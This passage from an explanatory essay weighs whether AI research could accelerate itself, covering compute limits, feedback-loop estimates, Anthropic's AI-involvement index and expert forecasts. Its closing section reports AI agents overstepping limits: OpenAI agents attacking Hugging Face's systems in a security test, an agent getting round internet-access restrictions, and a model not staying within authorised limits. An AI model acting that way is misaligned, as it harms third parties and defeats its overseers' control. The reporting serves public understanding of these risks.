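where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing at all until developers buy more chips. But the appendix also gives another explanation for the finding. Developers may have discovered methods that suit large models because they expected to have large models. Had their supply of chips stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that work better at a fixed size.

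Tim Dettmers had already doubted a singularity in this century because of his estimate of the brain's speed. In December 2025, he argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who imagine self-improving AI forget that computation is physical. He thought that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, and that graphics processors had stopped improving much in performance for their cost around 2018, apart from one-time gains such as using numbers with fewer bits. He expected only another year or two of worthwhile scaling.

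The computer scientist Dan Fu replied that developers were nowhere near the limits of the chips they already had. Some recent training runs had achieved only about a fifth of their hardware's theoretical speed, and the models available in 2025 had been trained on an older generation of machines. Using the chips perfectly would give at most a fivefold gain, which would delay the limit but not remove it. Dettmers's deadline has not passed. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in the world's AI computing capacity of about 3.3 times a year. That doesn't look like a slowdown, but the figure includes companies buying more chips as well as better ones.

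A software loop could in principle run on the electricity that existing data centres already use. A loop that depends on new chips needs factories and power stations, which take years to build. Better AI can help pay for them by earning more money. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop. Local opposition slows it further, and they report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers had noted that most feedback loops in nature peter out for lack of some resource, though he expected the available energy to last for many generations of machines.

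### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure whether AI research is already accelerating by itself. They multiplied three quantities, whose product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

The first is the return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort, counting staff and computing power, also roughly tripled. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1. The second is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its effective computation grows by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort, for which almost no evidence exists. They therefore worked out how large it would have to be:

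1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1

Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a survey in 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold benefit from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, this is

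4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. At that rate, making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient would raise research effort only about 1.8 times, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true benefit were twofold, each point would add only about 4 per cent.

The result is sensitive to the first quantity. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year if later training and other software are included. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would then be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from the 9 per cent they calculated to about 7 per cent. If research effort is growing much faster than they assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing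 going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it is best read as showing which numbers matter.

They also think the benefit of each point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Progress might also come in spurts. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, so AI could speed up that kind of work dramatically until no gains are left. Or machines could become much better at tasks with a quick, reliable test, such as making a program run faster, without improving equally at judging which research is worth doing. This is a modern version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle.

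In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare current AI systems that do research to robots that pick the apples on the lowest branches. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. The contest is a fair test of whether AI can find improvements after people have found the easy ones, but training a small model is a narrow sample of AI research.

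### What Anthropic's index shows

The most direct evidence from inside a company came in September 2026. Anthropic rated its own research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the job under close direction. It did not work entirely on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

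This is a very fast change, but a share of the work is not a measure of speed. Suppose that the 26 per cent now takes no human time and that people do the remaining 74 per cent 1.4 times as fast. The whole job then takes

0.74 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.53

of the original time, so research goes about 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate is consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

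The index also has weaknesses. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it from internal records, including messages on the office chat service Slack. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. No outside group has repeated the measurement at another company. Even an accurate index would not show whether returns are diminishing, because each improvement could be harder than the last even if machines led all the work.

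A low score on full autonomy would not rule out acceleration either, because AI could still make human researchers more productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticises the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Forecasts reflect the same uncertainty. In a small METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computation would triple in speed by 2029, while people with good forecasting records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at about 60 per cent. In September more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on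 the pace of AI. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. In October the investor Ben Horowitz took the more sceptical view, reported in EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, that the conditions for models to build improved successors were still unmet. Even if an AI system built its own successor, progress would accelerate only if the successor were better by a large enough margin.

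### Whether people could stop

Neither Chalmers nor Hutter claimed that a singularity was inevitable. Chalmers thought the most likely "defeaters", or things that would prevent one, were motivational. People might choose not to build such machines or might stop others from building them, and the machines might decline to create successors. Hutter called disinclination "the most (but not very) likely defeater". He compared the difficulty of halting AI research to the difficulty of acting on climate change, where market forces are hard but not impossible to resist.

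Events in 2026 gave some evidence that developers can slow down. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training afterwards. According to Axios, one pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of that kind until late August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

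These decisions contradict the simplest version of Vinge's claim, that competition leaves nobody free to hold back. A company with strong rivals gave up time and probably money because of what its machines had done. But the delays were short. If the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, it grows by only about 5 per cent in two weeks. OpenAI also stopped in response to particular failures and said it would resume training once it had better safeguards, so the pause was not a decision against building a more intelligent model.

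Competition is the main reason to expect such pauses to stay short. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not block advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about the technology a hoax. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said companies could set a safe pace themselves.

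Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that machines capable of fully building their own successors are not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions expect. The company thinks a lack of chips or energy is unlikely to stall progress. It wants a slowdown but keeps building, arguing that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead. It therefore proposes that laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others have done so, but no such arrangement existed in October 2026.
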